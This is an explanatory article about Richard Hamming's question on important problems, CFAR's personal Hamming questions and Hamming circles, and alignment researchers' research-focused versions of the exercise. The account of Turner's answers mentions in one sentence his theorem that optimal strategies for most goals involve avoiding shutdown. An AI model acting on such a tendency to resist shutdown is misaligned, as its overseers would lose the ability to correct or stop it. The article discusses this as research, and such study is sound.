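# Hamming Questions and Hamming Circles: CFAR's Exercises for Finding One's Most Important Problem, and Their Use in AI Alignment

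## What did Richard Hamming ask, and how did CFAR change the question?

Hamming questions are prompts for finding the most important problem in one's life or work and asking what keeps one from working on it. People answer them in writing, usually before a Hamming circle, a session in which about four people each get some 20 minutes of the group's attention on their problem. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning and planning techniques at residential workshops, developed both exercises. The name comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask scientists what the important problems in their fields were and why they were not working on them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have since used the exercises, and a version aimed at research fields, to decide what to work on.

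### The chemistry table

Hamming worked from the 1940s to the 1970s at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. The story of the question comes from *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk he gave after retiring. He set out to explain to about 200 people at a New Jersey research center why so few scientists make significant contributions.

Hamming recalled asking to join a table of chemists at lunch in the Bell Labs dining hall. He had worked with one of them, Dave McCall. He first asked what the important problems of their field were, and after a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time later he asked why they were at Bell Labs working on what they were doing if it was not important and they did not think it would lead to something important. That spring the chemists stopped welcoming him, and he had to find other company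 for lunch.

In the fall McCall stopped Hamming in the hall and told him the remark had "got underneath my skin". McCall said he had spent the summer thinking about what the important problems in chemistry were. He had not changed his research, but he thought the exercise was well worthwhile. A couple of months later Hamming noticed that McCall had become head of his department, and later still that he had joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard the others' names mentioned in scientific circles, which he put down to their inability to ask themselves the first question.

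Most retellings shorten the story. *The Hamming Question* (Raemon, 2019), a short post for users of the discussion site LessWrong to link to, opens with a two-step version and tells the lunch story later. In the short version, Hamming asks for the most important problems in a field, then asks why the person isn't working on them. One reader commented that they had first heard that Hamming asked all the questions on a single day. They then heard a second version, from someone with a family connection to Bell Labs, in which he asked them over three weeks and ended with "Why isn't that the same?" ISE Magazine (2025), which recommends the talk to engineers, stays closer to the transcript and lists three separate questions.

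People tend to leave out the middle question, but it matters because a chemist who names the important problems one week and his own projects another week has provided both of the things to be compared. Hamming's wording of the third question also allows for work that is unimportant in itself but will lead to something important, an exception the short version omits.

### A reasonable attack

Hamming warned his audience to be careful with the word "important". He said a problem is important because "you have a reasonable attack", meaning a plausible way to start, and not because of its consequences. By this definition, time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems, even though solving any of them would guarantee a Nobel Prize and as much money as one wanted. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them in his time, because nobody had an attack.

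The sensible reading is that an important problem needs both large consequences and a way to attack it, since all three of Hamming's examples would have enormous consequences. Taken literally, his remark would make any easy problem important. One can think of importance as payoff multiplied by tractability, so a problem is unimportant if there is no way to start on it or if its answer would change nothing. A field's list of important problems can therefore change suddenly when someone invents a technique, even if the payoffs stay the same. Accordingly, Hamming's great scientists carry a number of important problems in their heads and keep wondering how to attack them.

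The condition also makes Hamming's complaint fairer than it sounds in the short version. As far as he could tell, most scientists spent almost all their time on problems that they themselves believed were unimportant and unlikely to lead to important ones. He was not criticizing chemists for ignoring problems as intractable as teleportation.

It is less clear what people gain from working on important problems, and readers of Raemon's post disagreed about it. One took the talk as advice on professional success and pointed to the rewards Hamming dwells on, such as McCall's promotion and other people's Nobel Prizes. Another took "important" to mean having an effect in the world, with tractability mattering as much as the size of the effect. This reader also noted that Hamming treats fame as a hazard, as in his story of the physicist Walter Brattain, who weeks after his Nobel Prize could work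 only on great problems. The talk supports both readings. In the Brattain passage, Hamming also warns that famous scientists stop planting "little acorns" and try to get the big thing at once, so he was not telling everyone to drop their work for the largest problem in sight. CFAR's later versions leave this warning out.

Two further comments concern the condition itself. One reader thought the obvious answer to "why aren't you working on them?" was diminishing returns. If many able people already work on problem X, one more person may do more good on a less important problem Y that few people touch. Hamming didn't ask how many people were already working on a problem, and that does seem to be a gap. The other commenter thought AI alignment failed the condition because there was still no reasonable attack on it. But the stakes were so great, in this commenter's view, that people had to judge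 "reasonable" in a relative sense and try anyway. That may be the right policy, but it departs from Hamming, who made no allowance for stakes when he ruled out antigravity.

### From a field to a life

CFAR took its present name in 2012, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Anna Salamon, who often ran the organization, describes its standard event as a retreat of four and a half days with about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers, and says about 1,900 people have attended a program at least that long. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) also writes that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a center for technical research on AI safety, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in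 some other way. CFAR reported in 2017 that most of MIRI's staff had attended a workshop. The pandemic interrupted the program in 2020. In November 2025 CFAR held its first mainline workshop since 2022, according to its *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*, and it scheduled another for the autumn of 2026.

Many of the people who took up Hamming's story already believed they knew of an overwhelmingly important problem. CFAR nevertheless made his question personal. According to LessWrong's short definition, Hamming asked scientists about their fields, while CFAR's Hamming questions are prompts about the "biggest problems, bottlenecks, and unspoken desires in your life".

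CFAR's participant handbook shows the change at different stages. A commenter on Raemon's post copied out the 2016 edition's account, in which the weeks of lunches become a single, friendlier conversation. Hamming sits down with strangers and asks about their day-to-day work, then about the great unsolved problems of their profession and what a breakthrough would make possible. Once they are talking excitedly, he asks, "So, why aren't you working on that?" The passage adds that Hamming inspired some colleagues to rededicate their careers, which goes further than what McCall told him. Another handbook passage from the same thread recommends asking the question a few times a year to check whether one's actions match one's beliefs.

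The edition current when Raemon discussed the question already applied it to the reader's own life. In the version quoted in *The Hamming Question*, readers are to ask, at any given time, "What is the most important problem here", and what is keeping them from working on it.

*Appendix: Hamming Questions* (CFAR!Duncan, 2022), posted to LessWrong, cuts the anecdote to a few lines. It omits the rededicated careers and concedes that Hamming's questions were "somewhat annoying". It then proposes an "analogous" question for readers to ask themselves, about the most important problems in their lives and what is stopping them from working on them. One of the first prompts that follow replaces the word "problem" with "bottleneck". It compares a bottleneck to the slowest step in a chemical reaction, which sets the speed of the whole. A bottleneck is the one constraint that most limits progress, so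 removing it would help more than any other change and would be like "wishing for more wishes".

Asking about a bottleneck changes Hamming's question more than replacing "field" with "life" does. An important problem in chemistry is important for any chemist with the same tools, whereas a bottleneck is specific to one person at one time and may be dull, such as bad sleep or a conversation they keep putting off. The great scientists Hamming described also kept several problems in mind, while the handbook's prompts push people toward a single answer. In answering "what's stopping me?", people name an obstacle; in answering Hamming's third question, they had to justify their work. A chemist could only feel uncomfortable at Hamming's question or change his research, but someone who answers CFAR's may find the next thing to fix.

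CFAR's version drops Hamming's reasonable-attack condition. In the 2022 text, a problem can count as important even if the reader has no way to start on it, and one prompt is to consider good outcomes that the reader normally avoids thinking about because they seem too big or too impossible. Hamming would not have counted some of those as important problems. The prompt is still defensible, since people may misjudge what is impossible in their own lives more often than physicists misjudge whether antigravity is possible. But someone then has to check afterwards whether the problems are tractable.

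Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and cofounded the Future of Life Institute, described how the question was used at an early CFAR weekend for workshop alumni, in an account reprinted in Raemon's post. Twelve people spent the first weekend of May asking themselves and each other different forms of the question. They asked what their greatest bottlenecks were, and what would have stopped Krakovna if in five years she was not making a major impact on the world. Naps and silly games broke up what she called the "intense focus on mental pain points". On the last day, anyone who wanted feedback took a turn in the center of a circle while everyone else guessed at that person's biggest bottlenecks.

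Krakovna found even the guesses of people who knew her less well "surprisingly accurate", and she was grateful for them. Her judgment is the only measure of their accuracy, and by then the group had spent most of a weekend hearing about each other's difficulties. Her account does show a change in roles from Bell Labs, where the outsider asked and the expert had to answer. At the alumni weekend the outsiders also suggested answers, though the person in the middle was presumably the expert on the subject.

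### Is it still Hamming's question?

One commenter on Raemon's post thought it was a mistake to apply Hamming's question outside science, and linked to seven examples of people doing so. The commenter objected partly to the language, arguing that stretching a term hides the differences between the old thing and the new one, and assumes without argument that they are alike. The commenter also gave three ways research differs from other activities, each of which affects whether the question makes sense.

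First, a trained scientist can work on nearly any problem in their field, apart from practical limits such as funding, while people in many other domains lack that freedom. This objection seems right about Hamming's version, because "why aren't you working on it?" has force only if the person could be. It applies less to CFAR's version, which asks what is stopping the person and so treats a lack of freedom to switch as a possible answer.

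Scientific problems can also wait. If a whole field crowds onto one question and neglects another, the neglected one "will keep", in effect, whereas elsewhere the neglected work is often work that somebody has to go on doing. A parent's most important problem may well be their career, and the children still need dinner. (Not all research can wait either. Another commenter worried that if everybody worked on AI safety, some smaller risks to humanity's survival would get no attention at all, even if those risks added up to more than the big one.)

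The last difference, and the hardest of the three to answer, concerns the phrase "most important". In research the aim is knowledge, so the most important problem is presumably the one whose solution would yield the most understanding or make the most further work possible. A life has many aims. Some can't be measured against each other, others, like staying healthy, are never completed, and for any goal there are always further goals that would serve it. Asking about a "bottleneck" helps a little, because the slowest step is easier to identify than the most important thing, but a process has a slowest step only relative to some output. A person who wants to do good research and also be a good friend may have a different bottleneck for each, and would still have to decide which to work on.

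The commenter accepted that Hamming's question had value in science, but asked for an explicit defense of using it anywhere else. Raemon largely conceded the point about terminology, replying that people kept using the phrase and needed a page that explained it, but that this did not make it the best phrase. Raemon added that the handbook's wording was "fairly importantly a different question" from Hamming's, and that the community would sometimes need the original one, about scientific fields in which a person has extensive training.

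Raemon defended a middle version of the question, in which people ask what most needs doing in their field of expertise and whether they should be doing it. They can reasonably expect to understand that field deeply, so this version keeps the expertise that made the chemists' answers worth having. It is broader than a question about research, since a field may also need organizations and infrastructure, but much narrower than one about a whole life. Raemon thought that people concerned with risks to humanity's survival asked this version fairly often. Raemon also estimated that somewhere between 10 and 50 people in the effective altruism movement asked the question in its literal sense, about research, based on a few people who had said so outright and on some inference.

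## How are the Hamming questions and a Hamming circle carried out?

The 2022 instructions by CFAR!Duncan consist of nine written prompts, numbered 0 to 8, and a guide to running the circle. CFAR meant its handbook mainly as reference material for people who had already been to a workshop. Sabien (2021) admitted in *Participant Handbook* that CFAR doesn't know what happens when other people practice its techniques from the text alone.

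### The nine prompts

In Prompt 0, participants give their first thoughts on what their most important problem is. Some already know, and for them the other prompts serve as a check. CFAR!Duncan suggests that anyone who can't think of an answer should imagine another person identical to themselves and ask what that person's main bottleneck is. This presumably helps because people find it easier to be blunt about somebody else.

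Prompt 1 is the bottleneck question. The 2021 edition words it more practically, asking which key resource the reader has least of. Prompt 2 asks what readers feel they are not allowed to care about, and what they have to care about even though they would rather not. Answering it may help someone notice that they have taken up a cause purely out of duty.

In prompt 3, the reader imagines their life as a novel whose plot is dragging because the main character won't do the obvious next thing. The reader then names that thing. Unlike most of the prompts, this one brings up an action, probably one the reader has been putting off.

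Prompt 4 borrows the medical term pica. People with an iron deficiency sometimes eat ice cubes, because their urge to eat things containing iron gets distorted into an urge for things that only superficially resemble iron. In this prompt, readers consider what everything they are doing is a pica for. They look for a real need behind a habit that doesn't satisfy it, such as a need for company behind an evening of scrolling through social media. It's easy to overdo this, since one can invent a hidden need behind any habit, even one that people simply enjoy.

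In Prompt 5, readers ask which of their problems have the largest effects, by order of magnitude. They can consider effects on themselves separately from effects on the world. Sabien asks for changes that would make a person 100 or 1,000 times more satisfied or more useful, and explains that the question needs to be explicit because people respond only weakly to quantities. In one classic study, people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. If a problem's size affects how serious it feels so little, people need to estimate the size deliberately.

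Prompt 6 relies on feeling instead and comes from Focusing, a method the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin developed for putting vague inner sensations into words. The reader says "My life is fine" aloud and notices whether something catches in the throat. If so, they write down what caused it, imagine setting it beside them on a park bench, and say that apart from it their life is fine. Then they wait for the next catch. CFAR!Duncan expects most people to have three to five catches before the sentence feels true.

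Prompt 7 asks what captures the reader's curiosity the way a spinning plate captured the physicist Richard Feynman's. In Sabien's telling, Feynman had lost his enthusiasm for physics because he felt a duty to tackle only important problems. He decided to work on whatever interested him, and one day he became fascinated by the wobble of a plate that a man had tossed into the air. That kind of play eventually led to the work that won him a Nobel Prize. In the 2021 edition, the story was a separate essay after the prompts, with the moral that people don't always solve their most important problems by working on them relentlessly. The story is a little out of place among questions about importance, but it makes some of the same point as Hamming's warning about little acorns.

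Prompt 8 asks the reader to make a final choice by saying what feels most alive now and which problem is most important. There is no scoring rule, so if the arithmetic in prompt 5 points to one problem and an emotional reaction, such as a catch in the throat, points to another, the reader has to decide which to believe.

Other people have written their own sets of questions. Mark Xu (2020) posted two on LessWrong. In one, readers imagine a perfect life and compare it with their own. In the other, *Training Regime Day 19*, they answer as if they were potted plants, so a question about overwatering is about what they have too much of.

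### An invented example

Lena, a fictional participant, left a physics PhD three months ago to do alignment research and can't decide what to work on. For prompt 0, she writes, "I don't know which problem to pick." Under "bottleneck," she first writes that she hasn't read enough to judge the options. Then she notices that she has been reading for three months and is no closer to choosing, so reading probably isn't the bottleneck. She lacks any way to tell whether her own ideas are good.

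The novel prompt takes her a few seconds. Two months ago an experienced researcher offered to comment on anything she wrote. She has had two pages of notes ready for most of that time, and any reader of the novel would be shouting at her to send them. For the pica prompt, she thinks of the spreadsheet she updates most evenings, in which she scores fourteen research directions. She suspects that she wants someone to tell her she can do this work, and that the spreadsheet gives her a little of the same feeling. When she says "My life is fine", the first worry that comes up is money, and the second is that the researcher will read her notes and find them naive.

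Her answer to prompt 8 is, "I don't show my ideas to anyone who could tell me they're bad, so I never learn which ones to pursue." This is more specific than what she started with, and it suggests something she could do tomorrow. But she started with a question about alignment and ended with a problem of her own, and she still doesn't know which research problem matters most. (The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote separate prompts for that.) Lena's insight is also convenient because she is invented, and a real person in her position might simply need to read more.

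### Setting up the circle

A person with an answer like Lena's can take it to a Hamming circle. One facilitator, commenting on CFAR!Duncan's guide, considered the Hamming questions, or something like them, essential preparation. The guide describes the aim loosely, as some kind of progress on a large bottleneck, because people have brought such different problems. Some wanted to find a spouse or raise $250,000 for a startup. Others asked whether they personally could have a meaningful effect on risks to humanity's survival, or had only a sense that something wasn't right.

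The ideal size for a Hamming circle is four people. Three or five can also work, but with two or six the dynamic changes a lot. The participants need to know and trust each other at least a little. In principle strangers could trade attention, but CFAR!Duncan thinks most people can't be open enough with strangers. Partly for that reason, CFAR held its circles on the next-to-last evening of a workshop.

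The setting should resemble a late-night conversation among friends around a campfire. The room should be quiet and comfortable, with people sitting close together and low to the ground, no table between them and no second circle within earshot. Pillows and blankets help, as do snacks, hot drinks and maybe a little alcohol.

The session then goes like this:

1. Someone in charge introduces the exercise to the whole workshop, speaking softly to slow everyone down, and people split into their circles.
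2. Each circle spends one to three minutes in silence. People might breathe deeply or close their eyes.
3. Someone states the purpose aloud, even if everybody has done this before. They are there to make progress on their most pressing bottlenecks, which can be scary, and each person shows up for the others in exchange for the same.
4. Whoever feels most ready goes first, and someone else keeps time.
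5. The person whose turn it is explains the problem, in five minutes at most.
6. The group helps for the rest of the 20 minutes or so. The timekeeper gives a five-minute warning, and in the last minute asks whether the group needs longer. Any alarm should have a gentle sound, since it may go off at an emotional moment.
7. The group checks whether the person needs any aftercare, and takes a moment for thanks or a hug.
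8. Everyone takes a break of 5 to 10 minutes, and the next person's turn begins.

The limit on explaining matters because people can easily spend three quarters of their turn on background, which leaves only five minutes for help in a 20-minute turn. The limit also restricts how much the helpers can know. CFAR!Duncan's claim that each person has three to five times their usual working memory, life experience and perspective during the circle seems too generous, because three people with a five-minute briefing know very little about the problem, and different people's memories don't simply add up. But one of the three may well ask something that the person has never asked themselves.

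Everyone in the circle has to take a turn. Their problem can be small or vague, but it must be something they want the group's help with. CFAR!Duncan compares a person who plans only to help with someone who stays dressed while everyone else is naked, and says that this creates distance where the circle needs intimacy. The rule probably also makes it easier for the person in the middle to drop ordinary manners, since the others will soon do the same to them. That person should interrupt, redirect the talk and make blunt requests without worrying about whether the others are enjoying themselves. A person may give up their turn on the night if somebody else is in crisis.

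### Why the group doesn't start with solutions

The guide's advice on how to help is based on a model of behavior as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing means noticing that something is going on, and orienting means working out what kind of thing it is. It makes sense to choose a response and carry it out only after those two steps. In CFAR!Duncan's experience, the smaller problems people bring to other exercises are spread roughly evenly over the four steps, while the problems in Hamming circles are mostly in the first two. Large, persistent problems often have unexpected causes or are connected to habits and relationships that seem unrelated.

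In one of the guide's examples, a person has to speak at their father's funeral and has only angry, bitter things to say. Helpers could easily start thinking of nice things to say about the father, or ways to get out of the speech. Both assume the helpers know what the problem is, but nobody has asked yet. It could be grief, a dispute with the rest of the family, or a wish to tell the truth in public for once. The circle may even do harm if the group decides too early that the relatives aren't respecting this person's boundaries. Lena's circle could go wrong in the same way if she opened with her first answer, since three helpful people could spend 20 minutes recommending research topics.

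For this reason the five-minute limit has an exception. Someone who knows that something isn't working, but not what, can spend most of the turn describing what they have noticed, because that is how they work on the problem. The guide also tells people not to aim for a final solution. A good turn leaves them with a clearer view of the problem and some ideas to pursue.

This is sensible for problems people don't understand, but none of the steps involves choosing a next action, so someone can follow all the instructions and leave with a clear view of the problem but no plan. Another organizer, who commented on the guide, had run a couple of circles without feeling they had grasped how to run them well. They had some success with a five-hour format that addresses this gap. People work on something stuck in 25-minute blocks and check in with a partner about their focus during five-minute breaks.

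### How long it takes

CFAR!Duncan recommends about 90 minutes for three people, 130 for four and 140 for five. Each turn should last at least 20 minutes, so that nobody has to rush, and at most 40 to 50, because open-ended discussions wander and make less progress. These totals assume 20-minute turns with breaks of 5 to 10 minutes between them.

| People | Turns (20 min each) | Breaks | Recommended total | Time left over |
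|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 min | 10–20 min | 90 min | 10–20 min |
| 4 | 80 min | 15–30 min | 130 min | 20–35 min |
| 5 | 100 min | 20–40 min | 140 min | 0–20 min |

With four people, then, 20 to 35 minutes remain for the opening, the end of each turn and any overruns. That is enough to give one or two people the extra five or ten minutes that the guide suggests keeping in reserve, but not to give everyone half an hour. Four 30-minute turns with breaks would take 135 to 150 minutes, without counting anything else.

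The guide's recommended times don't quite fit a group of five. It advises shortening the turns instead of adding another 20 to 40 minutes, but five turns of the minimum length may use up all the time outside the breaks. A group of five has to stay later than recommended, shorten its breaks or take turns of less than 20 minutes.

One organizer, who had run circles a few times at CFAR and once elsewhere, commented on the guide that after four 20-minute turns with breaks, the group may be tired by the last person's turn, especially if the evening began with the written questions. Next time, the organizer would keep the worksheet and cut turns to 15 minutes, even with four people.

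The complaint is believable, but the remedy saves only 20 minutes in total, and if each person still takes five minutes to explain the problem, it cuts their time for help from 15 minutes to 10. The organizer also hadn't tried it yet. A group with the same worry could do the written questions on an earlier day, or split into circles of three, which would end about 40 minutes sooner and keep the full turns.

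### Cautions and drifting helpers

The setting encourages people to open up, and CFAR!Duncan warns against going too far. Participants should feel no moral pressure to bring a heavier problem than they are ready for, and there is nothing virtuous about driving oneself into a crisis. This is good advice, but it leaves the judgment to the person least able to make it in the middle of an emotional turn. If someone does go too far, the guide offers only aftercare and the option of using another person's turn.

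Circles work better when they are infrequent. Most CFAR staff and participants found one every 6 to 18 months very valuable, but the value dropped steeply when they held three within six months. CFAR!Duncan doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that a person's largest problem rarely changes in two months, so they tell the third circle much the same story as the first. The written questions are easier to repeat.

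Helpers can also lead the conversation away from what is useful to the person in the middle. The guide leaves it to that person to interrupt, but the facilitator who insisted on the written questions found that some people won't, and that helpers don't always notice when they have lost the person they are helping. This facilitator therefore watches for it. If Alice has talked for three minutes straight during Bob's turn, the facilitator apologizes for interrupting and asks Bob whether he wants to continue in this direction. Alice doesn't have to defend herself, and Bob can change the subject without having to interrupt her. The facilitator warned that a clumsy interruption can make things worse, and also recommended telling everyone at the start that helpers are there only to serve the person in the middle. When friends run a circle themselves, the timekeeper could watch for this and interrupt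 when needed.

### Pair debugging and circling

The Hamming circle most closely resembles pair debugging, a CFAR exercise in which two people work through one person's practical problem. CFAR!Duncan says the two proceed in fairly similar ways, except that people bring larger and more confusing problems to a circle, and success in a circle depends more on understanding.

The second difference may be smaller than it sounds. In *Pair Debug to Understand, not Fix*, Vaniver, an adjunct instructor at CFAR, argues that pair debugging should also lean heavily toward understanding. CFAR used to call the two people the debugger and the debuggee, which suggested that one had the problem and the other solved it. It later renamed them the protagonist, who explores the problem, and the helper. Vaniver passes on Duncan's advice that the worst way to succeed is for the helper to solve the problem, and the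 best is for both people to change so much that neither could have that type of problem again.

Vaniver's main argument is that if the right solution were visible from someone's first description of a problem, they would usually have carried it out already. A commenter on the post likewise found that when they presented a solution outright, it was often wrong in some way and the conversation got stuck, but their partners found the solution themselves, or a better one, when asked leading questions near where the commenter thought it lay. If this holds for small problems, it should hold at least as strongly for problems brought to a Hamming circle, where the helpers share 20 minutes and understand less of the background.

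Circling is a separate practice with a different purpose, though it has a similar name and people also do it sitting in a circle. According to *Circling*, a LessWrong post by someone with more than 400 hours of experience, a group of perhaps 4 to 12 people pays attention to what it is like to be together and sometimes reports on it aloud. Someone might say that they feel afraid, or that they imagine another person is bored, and then check whether that's true.

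Circling most resembles a Hamming circle in what circlers call a birthday circle, where the group focuses on one person. Even there, the others try to imagine being that person and notice what that is like for them, so their own reactions are part of the subject. In a Hamming circle, helpers put their reactions aside unless the person in the middle can use them. Circling also isn't about solving a problem. The post advises anyone who notices a group trying to solve one to say so aloud, for example, "I have a story we're trying to fix something."

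## How have alignment researchers used the questions to choose research problems?

Lena finished the life prompts knowing why she was stuck but not which research problem to pick. John Wentworth wrote a set of prompts for making that choice. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduced him as an independent alignment researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction, which roughly means working out mathematically which details of a system one can ignore and still predict what matters. Wentworth posted the prompts in March 2022 as *Research Hamming Questions* (Wentworth, 2022). They are about the reader's research field, as Hamming's original questions were, and leave out the reader's life.

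### Prompts for a whole field

Readers start with Hamming's first question, about the most important problems in their field, and then answer ten more prompts that approach it from different angles. Wentworth recommends setting a timer for at least two minutes per prompt, or five to ten in a longer version, so the whole exercise takes from about 20 minutes to nearly two hours.

Most of the prompts are for finding gaps in understanding. In the first variation, readers imagine that their field has reached perfection, then list what it has achieved that today's field hasn't and what stands in the way. The next prompt is about measurement, because progress in a field has often depended on a new way to measure something, whether an instrument like the thermometer or an idea like Claude Shannon's definition of channel capacity.

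To answer the framing prompt, readers look for places where researchers keep trying desperate ideas without making progress. Wentworth treats this as a warning that the researchers may have posed the problem in the wrong terms, in which case every hypothesis they can state will be false and working harder won't help.

Two prompts start from successful models. Several models that each work well in a different area may be explained by a single theory, as electricity, magnetism and optics were in the 19th century. If two successful models contradict each other, or a model that looks impossible keeps matching reality, somebody has probably made a false assumption without noticing, and readers try to find that assumption.

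Sometimes nobody knows which factors matter. A biologist who wants to grow a certain type of cell reliably may need particular signal molecules, a medium of the right elasticity, and something else that no one has thought to test. Other fields have a concept that everyone considers central but no one can define well. Wentworth calls a definition that keeps working in new situations the concept's "True Name". In his view, researchers had to use rough substitutes for causality's True Name until Judea Pearl and others supplied it.

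The remaining prompts are about people. Readers look for social barriers, such as bad incentives or groups that use different vocabularies for the same thing. They apply the idea of a pica, which CFAR used for personal habits, to research that looks relevant to the main problems but won't help with them. Then they guess how a few people with good judgment would answer. Wentworth closes with all three of Hamming's questions, including what the person is working on now, which most retellings omit. But he sets aside no time to answer the second and third, so the exercise is mainly a way to list problems.

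The list suits a field whose main difficulty is conceptual, and Wentworth thought alignment was such a field. The first step in *The Plan*, his overview of his research priorities, is to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency". A researcher who thinks alignment mainly lacks staff or political support would get little out of the prompts about unification and True Names, and would have to put most of their answer under social barriers.

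### One researcher's answers

Alex Turner almost certainly wrote the longest answer in the comments on Wentworth's post. The commenter was finishing a PhD, had worked on a method called AUP, and had recently recast a theory of power-seeking in terms of "retargetability", all of which matches the research history on Turner's website, turntrout.

Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP) is a way to stop an AI system from causing large side effects. Earlier researchers had defined an action's impact as how much it changes the world. Turner defined it as how much the action changes an agent's ability to get what it wants, so by his definition a bomb that goes off in an empty desert has little impact. AUP penalizes an AI system for changing its own ability to achieve randomly generated goals.

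For the perfection prompt, Turner imagined a field that could turn any reasonable training process into an aligned one with less than 5 percent overhead. Its theorems would show that a system very probably steers toward good outcomes. The first barrier he listed between the real field and this one was "We don't know what agents are." He added that researchers didn't know what alignment means or how to prove the right kind of theorem, and that their concepts probably weren't on the right track. He reached a similar conclusion from the measurement prompt, since nobody can measure how aligned a system is without knowing what alignment is.

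Under framing, he listed work that he considered flailing: iterated distillation and amplification (a plan to train each AI system to imitate what people can do with the previous system's help), eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting a model to report what it knows), AUP (his own method), and "basically everything else". Among theoretical approaches, he made tentative exceptions for logical induction (a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements), finite factored sets (a mathematical treatment of causation), and Wentworth's work. A list that long reflects his mood toward the field more than it helps in choosing a problem, though including AUP took some honesty.

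The prompt about incompatible assumptions produced the most concrete answer. Turner had proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. He found it strange that such a general tendency should depend on so precise a symmetry. He came to think that he had been looking at the wrong details, and that the tendency depends on whether a decision process is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it toward many different outcomes. The prompt is meant to encourage this kind of progress, but Turner had made it before he answered.

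Some of the other prompts suited him less well. On unification, he thought the field's partial models were already wrong in the areas they were meant to cover, and asked whether combining them would give anything but "more concisely stated wrongness". For unknown key factors, he wondered how to train a simulated robot to do between 2 and 10 jumping jacks per episode, and found he didn't know what to control. When asked for a concept without a True Name, he wrote "corrigibility" three times, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

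Under framing, he wrote that he had probably understood the philosophy of impact correctly, but that AUP was only a good trick for limiting impact and would break down under strong optimization. As far as he could tell, even a real solution wouldn't save the world. Under pica, he called impact measurement doomed, at least in the current paradigm, and said he was "basically done" working on it. It sounds like he had already made that decision and the exercise helped him explain it.

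Turner guessed how Wentworth would answer and expected little strong disagreement, except that Wentworth might think corrigibility less important. But he suspected that he had only made up something that sounded like Wentworth. He had reason to suspect this, because he had just called value learning doomed, and the second step of Wentworth's plan is "ambitious value learning", in which an AI system learns human values and acts on them. The two may still have agreed about what to do first. Turner asked for Wentworth's view by posting his notes under Wentworth's post.

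### What Turner did next

These opinions are from early 2022, and Turner's work has changed a great deal since. On turntrout, he dates the end of his work on impact measures and power-seeking to June 2022. By his account, he began developing shard theory in February, the month before Wentworth's post, so the post's questions are unlikely to have prompted it. Shard theory explains behavior by many drives that different situations activate, instead of by one fixed goal. He says he switched to experiments at the end of the year because AI was moving quickly and he wanted a concrete impact, he was tired of arguing on LessWrong, and a colleague had persuaded him that arguing online achieves little.

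In his March answers, Turner guessed that spending more time clearing up confusions was worth more than gaining experience with methods known to be broken. Within a year he was running experiments full time. Readers of his answers would probably not have expected this, though it isn't quite a reversal, since he may not have regarded the new methods as broken.

He then popularized steering vectors, which change a language model's output by adding a direction to its internal activations. Later he worked on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond as if irrelevant cues, such as a user's stated bias, weren't in the prompt. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and has since resigned over its sale of AI to the military, as he explains in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. MATS's *Team Shard*, a listing for winter 2027, describes him as an independent researcher working on "training invariants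 into model behavior".

His doubts about impact measures have held up, though partly for a different reason. In 2022 he worried that AUP would fail under strong optimization. By October 2024 he thought AI had developed differently than he had imagined, and that a robot built on a language model was unlikely to misread "clean the room" as permission to break the vases. He said the work hadn't yet mattered for advanced AI but might someday help AI agents check in before taking drastic actions.

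### The exercise in a training program

Wentworth also used the questions as a mentor at MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers and was then called SERI MATS. A participant described Wentworth's six weeks of online workshops, held in late 2022, in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (Rohan, 2022). On the first day of the last week, participants worked through Wentworth's post on the Hamming questions, spending five minutes writing on each section in a Google document. At that pace, the original question and its ten variations would take 55 minutes, nearly all of a workshop that usually lasted about an hour.

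The next day, participants used their answers to form new groups and make plans. On the third day they could present the plans and hear what Wentworth thought of them.

Rohan found the questions very useful overall, although some sections prompted more useful thoughts than others. But Rohan couldn't decide how to divide time between learning skills and doing direct research, and so felt unable to make great plans. Rohan thought the feedback session would have been more useful with a more concrete plan to discuss.

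Hamming asked his questions of experienced chemists, and beginners have less knowledge to draw on. On the first day of the program, when participants had to find things to disagree about, Rohan noticed having few independent views on alignment. The exercises in the weeks in between partly made up for this. Participants proposed solutions to alignment, tried to break them, and looked for the failures that kept recurring, which Wentworth considers the core problems. They also spent an hour or so writing down everything they knew about alignment. Rohan got few interesting ideas from a session on inventing measuring tools, in effect a longer version of the measurement prompt, and wanted more examples from the history of science first.

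Wentworth agreed in the comments that many of the exercises probably needed more time, and another participant had struggled to finish the same ones. Wentworth also thought people can't tell in advance which exercises will help them, so they have to try them all. Rohan posted the account in December, when it was too soon to know whether the plans had produced results.

By then Wentworth was also using the idea to judge other people's projects. After a similar feedback session with an earlier MATS group, he wrote *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (Wentworth, 2022), whose first principle is to tackle the Hamming problems instead of avoiding them. The most common failure he saw among alignment researchers was looking for clever ways around the hard parts, most often by leaving them to some future AI. This use of the exercise is stricter, because someone could answer all the questions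 carefully, conclude that building AI systems to help with alignment is the best available approach, and still be told by the mentor that this is avoidance. The two would then disagree about which problems are hard, and repeating the questions is unlikely to settle that.

Turner's own MATS stream uses a simpler method to choose projects. According to the winter 2027 listing, mentors talk through project ideas with each trainee. The listing doesn't mention Hamming questions.

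One CFAR alumnus adapted the exercise to a single work project, with 21 questions, such as whose advice the reader should obviously be seeking and what major part of the project to drop. People finish by choosing next actions, then return to their answers in a week or a month. Wentworth's version lacks both steps. The alumnus usually got the most from the first question, which was about the project's most important problems and what was stopping work on them. The other 20 were meant to catch anything it missed.

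### When there is no attack

Even a researcher who has answered all the prompts and is confident of the result shouldn't necessarily work on the problem at the top of the list. One reason is that Hamming counted a problem as important only if there was a reasonable attack on it, and it isn't obvious that alignment has one.

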